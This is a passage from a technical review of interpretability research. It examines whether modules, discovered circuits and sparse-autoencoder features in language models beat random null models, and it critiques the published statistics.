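These early studies used image-recognition networks, most of them small. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) extended the question to language models in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*. They divided the units on either side of a weight matrix into k groups and measured the share of the total squared weight on connections within groups. For groups of equal size chosen at random, this share is about 1/k.

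| Groups in Pythia-70m | Random baseline | Pretrained | After training to cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.601 | 0.983 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.240 | 0.966 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.946 |

Golechha and colleagues conclude that the clusters in pretrained networks are highly enmeshed. Their random baseline of 1/k is lenient, because searching for groups in shuffled weights would usually give a higher score. However, the pretrained scores may be flawed. The published algorithm groups a matrix's inputs and outputs separately and has no step to pair the two sets of groups. Without that step, even a perfectly modular matrix would score 1/k on average, so the pretrained scores are weaker evidence against wiring modules than they appear.

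In the second part of the study, which doesn't depend on that algorithm, the researchers assigned units to four arbitrary groups and trained the networks with a penalty on connections between groups. In a CIFAR-10 network, the resulting modules specialised in certain classes. For instance, one module was necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks. But groups in an ordinarily trained network also specialised by class. In a Gemma language model fine-tuned on chemistry questions, neither the modular nor the ordinary version specialised much by topic, and the modular one performed worse.

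This is good evidence that separate wiring doesn't by itself produce separate functions. It's less conclusive for language models, because the penalty applied to the MLP matrices and attention could still mix information between the groups. The modular networks did have one advantage, which was smaller circuits. On CIFAR-10, the circuits Golechha and colleagues extracted from the ordinary network had on average 61% more parameters than those from the modular one.

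### Communities in language models

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, applied community detection to whole weight matrices in three Llama-family models. They asked ChatGPT which cognitive skills the questions in 174 datasets required and pruned a model separately for each dataset. They then linked matrices that remained important for the same skills and grouped them with the Louvain algorithm, a common method for finding communities in graphs.

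The groups of matrices had significantly different skill profiles, but this test is circular because the matrices were linked by their skills in the first place. Fine-tuning provides a better test. Bhandari and colleagues fine-tuned either the group associated with the relevant skills, a random set of matrices of the same size, or all the matrices. Fine-tuning the skill-related group had no clear advantage in accuracy over fine-tuning the random set, and fine-tuning all the matrices worked best. When they grouped the skills instead of the matrices, the groups matched standard categories from cognitive science no better than chance.

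*From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026) clusters SAE features of GPT-2 small by which tokens occur together near their strong activations. It finds families such as punctuation patterns and code templates, which clustering by the features' output directions doesn't recover. The groups are stable across random seeds, but that doesn't replace a comparison with a null model, since an algorithm can divide a continuum in the same place every time.

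The most convincing evidence for modules so far comes from the interpretability company Goodfire. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) grouped neurons by function instead of wiring. For each of ten million prompts, they estimated which MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B most influenced the predicted next token, and kept the top five in each layer. They linked neurons that appeared together far more often than their individual frequencies would predict, then searched for communities of up to 128 neurons at several resolutions.

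They tested each community on new prompts by ablating neurons in some or all of the layers it spans. A community explains part of a prediction if it passes three tests:

1. Removing the community changes the prediction substantially.
2. Removing all the MLP neurons in those layers also changes it substantially.
3. Removing all of them except the community leaves the prediction nearly unchanged.

The second and third tests leave on a few neurons that matter for a large share of prompts.

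One community has six neurons in six layers and, after "an", promotes words that start with a vowel. The researchers measured changes in the prediction by KL divergence, which is zero if the next-token probabilities stay the same. Removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons usually had almost no effect. Keeping only the six neurons and four of the always-on neurons, out of about 86,000 in those layers, gave a median divergence of 0.053.

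Six random neurons are an easy null to beat, because most neurons have little influence on any given prediction. For the whole collection of communities, Shilov and colleagues used a stricter null, swapping neurons between communities within each layer. The swaps preserve each community's size and layers, and the number of communities each neuron belongs to. They change only which neurons are grouped together. Shilov and colleagues then ran the same tests on the shuffled communities, including the search over sets of layers.

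The real communities explained at least one layer's contribution for 9.94% of prompts, and the shuffled ones for 2.91%. The comparison appears to use a single shuffle, so there is no p-value, but such a large gap over 850,000 prompts is unlikely to depend on which shuffle was drawn. The grouping therefore carries information about function.

These modules are small and cover a limited part of what the model does. In the full experiment, they explained at least one layer's contribution for 10.3% of prompts, and the contribution of 12 or more layers for 3.3%. The tests left attention and all other layers intact. The method looks only at the last token position, so it misses mechanisms that work across positions. When an AI model classified the communities found at one resolution, it labeled 42% as completing common phrases such as "each other" and only 4% as performing retrieval or computation.

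Many communities may also consist of neurons that do the same job rather than different ones. In the "an" community, removing any single neuron hardly changes the prediction, and one of the six produces most of the effect when the others are removed. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting, and it resembles the near-copies that dropout produces. Other communities depend on a single neuron. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. A shuffled community that happened to include such a neuron might pass the tests mostly because of it, which could explain some of the 2.91%.

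## Do discovered circuits do better than random subnetworks?

Most published circuits reproduce a network's behaviour far better than random subnetworks of the same size, which is good evidence that the choice of connections matters. But random subnetworks are a weak baseline, and several quite different circuits in the same network may all outperform them.

### How researchers find and score a circuit

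In the computation graph, an edge means that one component, usually an attention head or MLP layer, reads another's output from the residual stream. The best-studied task is indirect object identification, the Mary and John task described earlier. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search for circuits with an algorithm called ACDC:

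1. Choose prompts that show the behaviour, and pair each with a corrupted prompt that lacks it, such as the same sentence with different names.
2. Run the network on the corrupted prompts and store its activations.
3. Start with the whole graph and work backwards from the output. At each edge, replace the signal with the stored one and measure how much further the predictions move from the original network's, using KL divergence.
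4. If the increase is below a threshold τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise put it back.

In the greater-than task, GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

Testing edges one at a time is slow. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of every edge at once, then keeps the edges with the largest estimates. A variant called EAP-IG averages the gradients over several points between the corrupted input and the normal one.

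To score a circuit, researchers run it with corrupted signals, averages or zeros on all the other edges. Some report the KL divergence from the full network, where lower is better. Others report the share of the behaviour that the circuit recovers:

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_corrupted) / (m_full − m_corrupted)

Here m is a task score, such as the gap between the output scores of the two names. If the gap is 4 in the full network, 0 on corrupted prompts and 3 in the circuit, faithfulness is 75%. The ratio becomes erratic when the full and corrupted scores are close. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) gives an example in which it reached 2.15 because they differed by only 0.12.

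The choice of which edges to keep when scoring a circuit matters even more. Some studies keep only the circuit's own edges, while others keep every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that the looser method raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Any random subgraphs used for comparison therefore need the same scoring method as the circuit.

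### Null models for circuits

| Null model | Keeps | What beating it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Random edges | The trained weights and the number of edges | The choice of edges matters |
| Random paths | The same, plus unbroken routes from input to output | These routes work better than others |
| Draws from the complement (all edges outside the circuit) | The trained weights and the number of edges | The circuit's edges matter more than the rest |
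| Reset network | The architecture, the search and the typical size of activations | The search depends on something the network learned |

Random edges are the easiest null to beat, because they may not even connect the input to the output. Random paths remove that handicap.

Baselines that use random edges, random paths or draws from the circuit's complement don't account for the search that found the circuit. ACDC tests thousands of edges and keeps those that help, while each random subgraph is drawn only once. Scoring the circuit on new prompts protects against overfitting to the prompts used in the search, but it doesn't show that training produced the circuit. A search through an untrained network could also find a subgraph that reproduces that network's output better than random subgraphs do.

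Conmy and colleagues therefore repeated the search on a "reset network". They permuted the query, key and value weights of the attention heads and the bias terms of the MLP layers, which disrupts the network's behaviour but hardly changes the average size of the activations. This null alters the network less than full reinitialisation does, because the embeddings and many other weights keep their trained values.

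Conmy and colleagues then searched the reset network for a subgraph that reproduced the trained network's predictions on an induction task. ACDC and two rival methods came much closer to those predictions when they searched the trained network. The two rivals also made some progress on the reset network, especially when they replaced missing signals with zeros. Conmy and colleagues take this as a sign that the two rivals are more likely to find circuits that don't exist.

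### Five tests of six circuits

Circuit testing began with *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024), which tested six circuits from earlier work. Two came from Tracr, a tool that compiles a program into a transformer, so the correct circuit is known in advance. The other four were the induction circuit, from a two-layer model; the docstring circuit, which predicts argument names in Python documentation, from a four-layer model; and the indirect-object and greater-than circuits, from GPT-2 small.

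Three of the tests compare a circuit with an ideal:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit should outscore the full network on about half the inputs, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points either way.
- **Independence.** After removal of the circuit, the scores of the remaining network should be statistically independent of the full network's scores. The test measures dependence with HSIC, the quantity behind CKA, and compares it with the values from shuffled scores.
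- **Minimality.** The circuit should contain no unnecessary edges. To learn how much an unnecessary edge matters, the researchers added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new edges and recorded the change in score. They repeated this 1,000 or 10,000 times. An edge of the circuit counts as unnecessary if its removal has clearly too little effect to exceed 90% of these changes.

| Circuit | Inputs on which it outscored the network | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
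|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Identical scores | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | 3% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | 10% | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | 24% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | 7% | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The docstring circuit's only reported pass, on the minimality test, is doubtful. The main text lists the circuit as minimal, but an appendix reports that it failed, with fewer than half of its edges standing out from the random ones.

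Failing the equivalence test isn't strong evidence against a circuit, because the test counts how often the circuit outscores the full network and ignores the margin. A circuit that scored 1% below the full network on every input would fail despite being an excellent approximation.

Passing these tests can also be weak evidence for a circuit, because a circuit passes whenever they detect no significant fault. The induction circuit passed the independence test with a p-value of 0.67, but its dataset had only 40 text sequences. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss real faults.

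The other two tests compare the circuit with random ones. For the sufficiency test, the researchers built 100 random circuits by adding random paths from input to output until each circuit reached a chosen size. To pass, the discovered circuit's probability of beating a random one had to be significantly above 90%. With 100 random circuits, this requires at least 96 wins, which also puts the Monte Carlo p-value just below 0.05.

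All four circuits from trained models did much better than random circuits, even large ones. The docstring and induction circuits beat random circuits containing 30% of their model's edges. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits beat random circuits containing 90%.

The second result is less impressive than it sounds. If a random circuit included each edge independently with 90% probability, it would contain all of 100 particular edges only 0.003% of the time. Even a very large random circuit therefore almost always lacks an edge the task needs. Shi and colleagues reasoned that a random circuit should match the real circuit about as often as it contains the real circuit, and their curves roughly fit this prediction.

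The test for partial necessity compares the damage from removing a circuit with the damage from removing a random subnetwork of the same size. Removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing random subnetworks drawn from the rest of the model. Removing the docstring circuit didn't do more damage than removing subnetworks drawn from the whole model, but those subnetworks can include some of the circuit's own edges.

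Removing just the circuit can also do more harm than removing the whole network. This happened in the greater-than and indirect-object tasks when corrupted prompts supplied the replacement signals, but not when the replacements were zeros. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removal isn't enough to judge a circuit, since it partly depends on artefacts of the dataset.

They also removed edges from the circuits themselves, starting with the least important. The greater-than circuit kept its faithfulness after losing about 50% of its edges, and the indirect-object circuit after losing about 20%. A circuit can therefore easily beat random ones even if half of its edges are unnecessary, because the sufficiency test measures the edges together, not individually.

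### Recent comparisons with random edges

Bayat Makou and colleagues used ACDC to find 75 circuits in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy a word from an earlier occurrence of the same sequence. They compared each circuit with 100 random sets with the same number of edges, and every circuit beat all 100. Removing the circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 cases and to at most 0.44% in the other six.

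Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, looked for circuits that distinguish living agents from inanimate causes. A model should predict a person after "The bridge was inspected by the", but something like a storm if the verb is "flooded". They used EAP-IG on four models, including GPT-2 small and Llama 3.2 3B, and took the smallest circuit that reached 85% faithfulness. These circuits were 86 to 94 percentage points more faithful than random sets with the same number of edges.

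Those gaps are about as large as the circuits' faithfulness scores, so the random edges must have recovered almost nothing. The comparison therefore adds little to the faithfulness scores.

The removal experiments are more informative. Removing the 20 highest-ranked edges reduced faithfulness to below 10% in every model, while removing other groups of 20 edges reduced it far less. The circuits were still partly specific to the original task. On different sentences with names as the answers, they were 5% to 52% accurate, compared with 84% to 94% for the full models.

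A harder null would keep part of the circuit and randomise the rest. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made such variants for another purpose in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. They replaced anywhere from one component to 75% of the components in each published circuit with components from outside it, keeping the size fixed. The variants' average performance generally fell as they replaced more of the circuit. This is stronger evidence for the published circuits than a comparison with random edges, because many of the variants still contain most of the working parts.

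Discovered circuits don't always do better than random subnetworks. Wu and Barez searched for the circuits behind a model's answers to individual astronomy questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the circuits found by EAP-IG did better than random ones only once they included about 100,000 edges, or 26% of the total.

Wu and Barez blame the search method. They ran it on each question and on nine paraphrases, then kept whichever of the ten circuits was most faithful on the original question. With this method, circuits containing 1.3% of the edges recovered about 60% of the model's performance on MMLU questions. A fair comparison should also use the best of ten random subgraphs. However, chance alone is unlikely to explain the circuits Wu and Barez found for one indirect-object prompt. Each had only 500 of GPT-2 small's edges, and all of them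 shared 66.

### Why the sizes have to match

Larger subgraphs usually reproduce more of a network's behaviour, so a fair comparison requires random subgraphs with as many edges as the circuit. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) shows that matching edge counts may not be enough.

Mahale tested how much a circuit depends on the analyst's choices. The study ran 15,840 combinations of published options, such as search methods, types of ablation and faithfulness metrics, on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed rule described each circuit as mostly in early, middle or late layers, and as small, medium or large. The flip rate is the probability that two combinations picked at random give different descriptions.

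For the null, Mahale replaced each circuit with a random set of edges of the same size:

| Pairs compared | Flip rate, discovered circuits | Flip rate, random circuits |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Pairs of equal size | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Both with 10 edges | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Both with 200 edges | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Both with 500 edges | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Both with 1,000 edges | 0.51 | 0 |
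| Both with 10,000 edges | 0 | 0 |

Discovered circuits look less stable than random ones over all pairs, but more stable when the paired circuits are the same size. Sizes ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and Mahale's counts imply that about 79% of all pairs compare circuits of different sizes. Many of those pairs flip only because the statement mentions size. Large random circuits are also trivially stable, because those with 1,000 or more edges touch all 156 attention heads and MLP layers and so always produce the same statement. The overall comparison was misleading even though each random circuit had the right size, because the flip rate included pairs of circuits with different sizes.

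The equal-size average has weaknesses too. Circuits with 10 edges supply about 53% of the equal-size pairs, and between 500 and 2,000 edges the random circuits are more stable. The smallest circuits also produced the right name only about 51% of the time, so many of them barely performed the task. It's safer to report each size separately than to rely on either average.

Mahale also reports that the median pair of circuits shares only 4% of its edges, measured as the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Differences in size explain much of this low overlap. A 10-edge circuit and a 10,000-edge circuit can share at most 0.1%, even if the larger contains the smaller. By Mahale's counts, about 47% of pairs differ so much in size that they couldn't share more than 4%. The median is therefore weak evidence that analysts find different mechanisms.

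However, the two most common statements contradict each other. One places the behaviour in early layers and accounts for 41% of the circuits, while the other places it in late layers and accounts for 28%. When Mahale left size out of the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs still differed in layer. The study covers one model and one task, so the numbers may be quite different for other models or tasks.

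### Why beating a null doesn't make a circuit unique

The toy system described at the start, which outputs 1 if node A or node B is 1, has three perfectly faithful circuits: A alone, B alone, and both together. Ten such pairs in a row have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 perfect circuits, because each pair has the same three options. Of these, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 include only one node from each pair, so no node can be removed. All 59,049 would outperform a null model with no working pathway.

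The circuit a researcher reports can depend on the order of the search. Conmy and colleagues built a one-layer transformer in which an MLP layer outputs 1 if either of two attention heads does. ACDC removed whichever head it tested first, because the other still produced the right output, and then had to keep the second head.

No circuit in the toy system meets all three of the ideals that Shi and colleagues tested. If the circuit contains only A or only B, the rest of the network can still do the task through the other one, so the circuit doesn't contain everything that matters. If the circuit contains both, either one could be removed, so the circuit isn't minimal. A published circuit might therefore fail one of these tests because the network has a backup, even if the researchers made no mistake.

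Bayat Makou and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Méloux and others that listed every valid explanation of small networks trained on Boolean functions, which are rules such as "A or B". Many different circuits reproduced the output without error, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. The number of explanations rose steeply with network size. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, exhaustive searches also found many incompatible explanations for random networks.

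A related method, causal abstraction, tests whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. Researchers match each variable in the algorithm to some part of the network's activations, then swap that part between two inputs and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work by Sutter and others (2025) showing that such methods can produce explanations even for random networks. A flexible enough matching procedure may create much of the apparent match itself, just as a powerful probe can memorise labels. Researchers should therefore also run the matching procedure on re-randomised networks.

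In larger models, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits with different edges can do the same job. They repeated the copying task with words from different frequency bands, from rare to common, and each band seemed to have its own circuit. But in the largest model, even two circuits found from different samples of the same band shared only about 39% of their edges on average.

They then tested the edges that appeared in only one band's circuits. Adding these edges to a core that all the circuits shared improved performance on other bands 81% to 97% as much as on the edges' own band. In models above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most bands alone recovered at least 99% of a circuit's performance. Apparently the search picks one of many interchangeable sets of edges, so we can't learn much about word frequency from its choice. The researchers also trained small transformers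 to use two different mechanisms depending on a cue, and the same tests did detect that difference.

Mahale's circuits were less interchangeable. Whether one circuit got an example right was almost unrelated to whether another did. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was nearly as low among large circuits, which had accuracies of up to 95%, so the failures of the smallest circuits don't fully explain the low agreement. Some of the difference may be because Mahale varied the search method and the type of ablation, while Bayat Makou and colleagues kept theirs fixed.

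### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

If several circuits beat the null, one way to choose among them is to take the most faithful. Geng and colleagues tested this method on pairs of circuits of equal size, measuring faithfulness by KL divergence. They checked how often it favoured the worse circuit, meaning the one that, on new prompts, less often gave the full model's answer or, in the greater-than task, a correct answer.

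For circuits from four automatic search methods, this happened in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method. These figures cover four tasks in pretrained language models, with replacement signals taken from other prompts. Choosing the wrong circuit lost one or two percentage points on average. Some disagreement is inevitable, because KL divergence compares all the probabilities while the other measure counts only the final answer. These errors are far too small to cast doubt on a circuit that beats random edges by 86 points, but they matter when choosing between two good circuits.

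The type of ablation can make the problem much worse. When Geng and colleagues replaced missing signals with zeros, choosing between two edited greater-than circuits by faithfulness gave the worse one 53% of the time, slightly more often than chance. The average loss in those cases was about 26 points.

Geng and colleagues think the replacement signals partly cause the wrong rankings, because the circuit's components receive inputs they wouldn't get in the intact network. To test this, they chose 100 pairs that faithfulness had ranked wrongly and restored some of the original signals outside the circuits. This corrected the ranking in 96 of them, including on new prompts.

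The experiment shows that these rankings depend on the replacement signals. But the search had up to 50 tries to correct each pair, and some signals might also reverse a correct ranking. A useful null would be to run the same search on correctly ranked pairs, trying to reverse them. If it succeeded nearly as often, the 96 corrections would mainly show that these rankings are fragile.

### Can more interventions settle the question?

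*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that richer and more targeted interventions can reduce the ambiguity from redundant pathways. In the toy system, forcing A to 1 rules out the circuit with only B, and forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A, which leaves only the circuit with both nodes. In the chain of ten pairs, forcing each of the 20 nodes to 1 in turn would reduce the 59,049 candidates to one.

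The surviving circuit contains nodes that the network could do without, so a researcher who wants a complete account of the mechanism can't also have the smallest circuit. Ablating one node of a redundant pair wouldn't reveal the redundancy, because the other takes over. Ablating edges in pairs would, but GPT-2 small has about 528 million pairs of edges. Forcing activations to chosen values avoids searching through those pairs, but real activations aren't limited to 0 and 1, and an unusual value may push the network into a state it never reaches by itself.

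A less demanding option is to remove the circuit and search again. Punzo and colleagues did this with their animacy circuits and found no strong replacement in what remained. This is evidence against a separate backup circuit that the search could have found, but it doesn't rule out alternative circuits that share edges with the original.

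## Do learned features do better than random ones?

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so many researchers instead look for features as directions in activation space, most often with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). On the usual metrics, SAEs score only slightly better than versions where the network, or part of the SAE, is random. A few stricter tests do distinguish learned features from random ones.

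### How an SAE works

An SAE reads an activation vector x, turns it into a longer list z that is mostly zeros, and rebuilds x from that list:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. The encoder weights W_enc determine which inputs activate each feature, and f sets most entries to zero. In the traditional version, training minimises

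‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of z)

where a larger λ means fewer active features. Newer versions control sparsity differently. TopK keeps the k largest entries for each token, BatchTopK keeps the largest across a whole batch, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature. The dictionary is usually many times larger than the vector. For Gemma-2-2B, whose vectors have 2,304 numbers, a typical SAE has 73,728 features, of which perhaps 160 are active on a given token.

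Nobody knows a language model's true features, so researchers use indirect scores:

- Explained variance measures reconstruction. It is 1 minus the squared error divided by the total variance of the activations.
- For automated explanation, a language model reads the texts that activate a feature most and describes what they have in common. A model then uses the description to predict which other texts activate the feature.
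- Sparse probing picks the feature that best separates texts with a concept from texts without it, then measures how accurately that feature alone predicts the concept.
- Causal editing replaces some feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should now place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French.

### A random network

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used four variants of each model:

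- the trained network
- a copy with every weight redrawn from a normal distribution, matching the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
- a similar copy that kept the trained embeddings
- the network as it was before the first training step

They also ran a noise control, which kept the trained network but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so a word like "cat" had no consistent embedding. They scored the explanations of 100 features from each SAE.

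In the largest model, the trained and random variants had overlapping explanation scores, while the noise control scored close to chance. Reconstruction scores were also broadly similar. In the smallest models, explanations scored lower for random networks, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Networks with redrawn weights resembled the trained network more closely than the initial network did. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because redrawing preserved the size of the weights, which is a good reason to match it in a null model.

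The trained and random networks did differ in the range of tokens that activated a feature, which Heap and colleagues measured by entropy. A feature that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained networks, the average entropy rose from layer to layer. In random networks it stayed low, so most of their features responded to one token or a few. The noise control had high entropy in every layer, so high entropy isn't enough by itself. Only the trained networks combined high entropy in later layers with good explanation scores.

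This helps to explain the similar scores, because single-token features are the easiest to explain, as a commenter notes in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a LessWrong discussion of the result. "Fires on the word 'file'" describes such a feature perfectly, and a model can apply that description without error. The discussion also quotes a 2023 report by the AI company Anthropic, which had already run an SAE on a one-layer language model with random weights. Anthropic found many single-token features but couldn't make much sense of the others. Explanation scores did distinguish the trained version of that small model from the random one, which fits the pattern in Pythia.

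A random network's activations may also have real sparse structure. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of features and D holds their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which has the same sparse features in new directions. An SAE that finds these features describes the activations correctly, even though training didn't create them. Nonlinear layers complicate this argument, but in toy experiments Heap and colleagues found that random two-layer networks kept much of the structure. The networks' outputs looked fairly sparse even when the inputs were Gaussian noise, so random networks may also create some apparent sparsity.

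### Tests that separate trained from random networks

Chess is a harder test, because the position on the board depends on combining many moves. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews a 2024 study in which Karvonen and others trained SAEs on a transformer that reads chess games as lists of moves. They scored the SAEs on coverage, which is how well single features identify properties of the board, and on how well the most precise features together reconstruct the board.

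| | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| SAEs on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| SAEs on a random network | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Linear probes on the trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The SAEs clearly found something that training had put there, although they missed much of what the probes detected. This test can still give misleading scores if it counts pieces on their starting squares. At an early layer, where probes found little information about the board, reconstruction scored 0.52 with those pieces included and 0.01 without them.

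Heap and colleagues reply that the input to a language model is already sparse in a meaningful way, because a rare word usually has a specific meaning. A useful chess concept, such as a fork, needn't be rare, so a random network has less meaningful sparsity to pass on in chess. I think that makes chess a better test of learned features, but it also limits what the result implies about language models.

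*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a large difference between trained and untrained language models, using small groups of raw activation dimensions instead of an SAE. In untrained versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, none of 175 candidate features reached the required score of 0.75, and an unsupervised search found no features in 200 attempts. In an untrained Mistral 7B, 11 of the 175 reached that score, and the search found one feature, which fired on unrelated tokens such as "itched" and "EqualTo". The comparison uses one random seed per model.

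### A random dictionary

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised part of the SAE. They compared fully trained SAEs with three baselines:

- The frozen decoder has random feature directions that never change, while the encoder learns as usual.
- The soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point must stay at or above 0.8.
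- The frozen encoder has random encoder weights, while the thresholds and the feature directions learn.

They trained all of these on 500 million tokens, using activations from two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B. Their headline comparison is 0.87 for the baselines against 0.90 for trained SAEs on automated explanation, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The probing and editing figures come from different baselines, as the full results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma show:

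| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No baseline matched the trained SAE on everything. The frozen decoder, whose directions are completely random, was much worse at causal editing. At the other two sites, every SAE, trained or frozen, scored close to 0.5 on editing, so the test could hardly distinguish them.

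Across all the frozen variants and sites, trained SAEs were significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. These results also make "match" too strong a word. With only three seeds per SAE, a non-significant gap is weak evidence that two methods are equal.

The gaps are still small compared with the noise in some of the scores. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) evaluated the same SAE five times with different random seeds. On single-feature probing, two scores from one run each must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable, which is more than the 0.03 in the headline comparison. A newer version of the test uses 113 datasets instead of 5 and needs a difference of only 0.004. The frozen comparisons would be worth repeating with that version.

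### How random are the frozen baselines?

A minimum cosine of 0.8 lets a direction turn up to 37 degrees from its random start. The trained direction can then combine 0.8 of the starting direction with 0.6 of a learned direction perpendicular to it, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so 0.6 is nearly 30 times larger than chance. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen direction has essentially no chance of coming within the 0.8 limit of an arbitrary true feature, but a cosine of 0.6 with the feature may be enough for an edit to work.

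Their own results with tighter limits support this reading:

| Minimum cosine with the random start | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0.67 | 0.56 |

(The last row uses the same kind of random start as the others, so it differs slightly from the frozen decoder in the previous table.) The editing score falls steadily as the directions are allowed to move less, and it drops sharply when they can't move at all. The sparse probing score shows no such trend. Korznikov and colleagues, however, describe both scores as largely stable down to 0.95.

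Probing has less reason to depend on the decoder directions. Probing and explanation scores both depend on which inputs activate a feature, which the encoder determines, and both decoder baselines still train the encoder. Only the frozen-encoder baseline makes the activation patterns random, and it did worse on probing. About 30% of its features had explanation scores above 0.7, which is surprisingly many for random patterns, but it still fell far short of a trained SAE, whose features averaged 0.90.

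The decoder baselines expose a gap in the evidence. To steer a model with an SAE, people add a feature's direction to the activations, and they often choose the feature by its explanation. If explanations score nearly as well when the directions are random, a good explanation is weak evidence about the direction.

### Good reconstruction from the wrong features

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each data point by adding about 20 of them. Each SAE had 3,200 features and the right level of sparsity. They counted a true feature as recovered if some SAE direction had a cosine above 0.8 with it. The best of 3,200 random directions would reach only about 0.35.

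In the more realistic version, a few features were common and most were rare. All four architectures explained about 71% of the variance. JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka (a nested design) recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, while TopK recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

Differences in how often the features fire make that result less paradoxical. The firing rates ranged from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 300,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The most common 7% to 9% of features therefore account for 50% to 59% of all firings, so an SAE that learned only these could explain much of the variance.

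In the simpler version, all features were equally common, so frequency can't explain why BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features even though it explained 67% of the variance. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, so the task was solvable. However, TopK had no such advantage on real activations, where its frozen versions again came close to the trained one.

### Does any score pass both nulls?

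If learned and random features get the same score, the score can't tell them apart, though the learned features may still be good. Heap et al. and Korznikov et al. both present their results as criticism of the evaluations, not as proof that SAEs fail. But a claim that relied on such a score needs other evidence.

Some scores have failed more basic checks. Two tests in the standard benchmark remove features and measure the effect on classifiers. Chanin found that scores on both can get worse as an SAE trains. One of the tests, targeted probe perturbation, also gave a higher score for a random transformer than for a trained one. Shi and colleagues note in their survey that this score is relative to the network's own probe accuracy, which starts much lower in a random network.

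The most promising test against a random dictionary uses the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) uses the known circuit for this task to test whether changing only a few SAE features has the same effect as swapping in a whole activation from a sentence with different names. According to the survey, an SAE with a frozen decoder did markedly worse than trained SAEs.

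| Score | Against a random network | Against a random dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | Similar | Trained SAEs better |
| Automated explanation | Similar in large models | Small gap |
| Entropy across tokens | Trained higher in later layers | Unknown |
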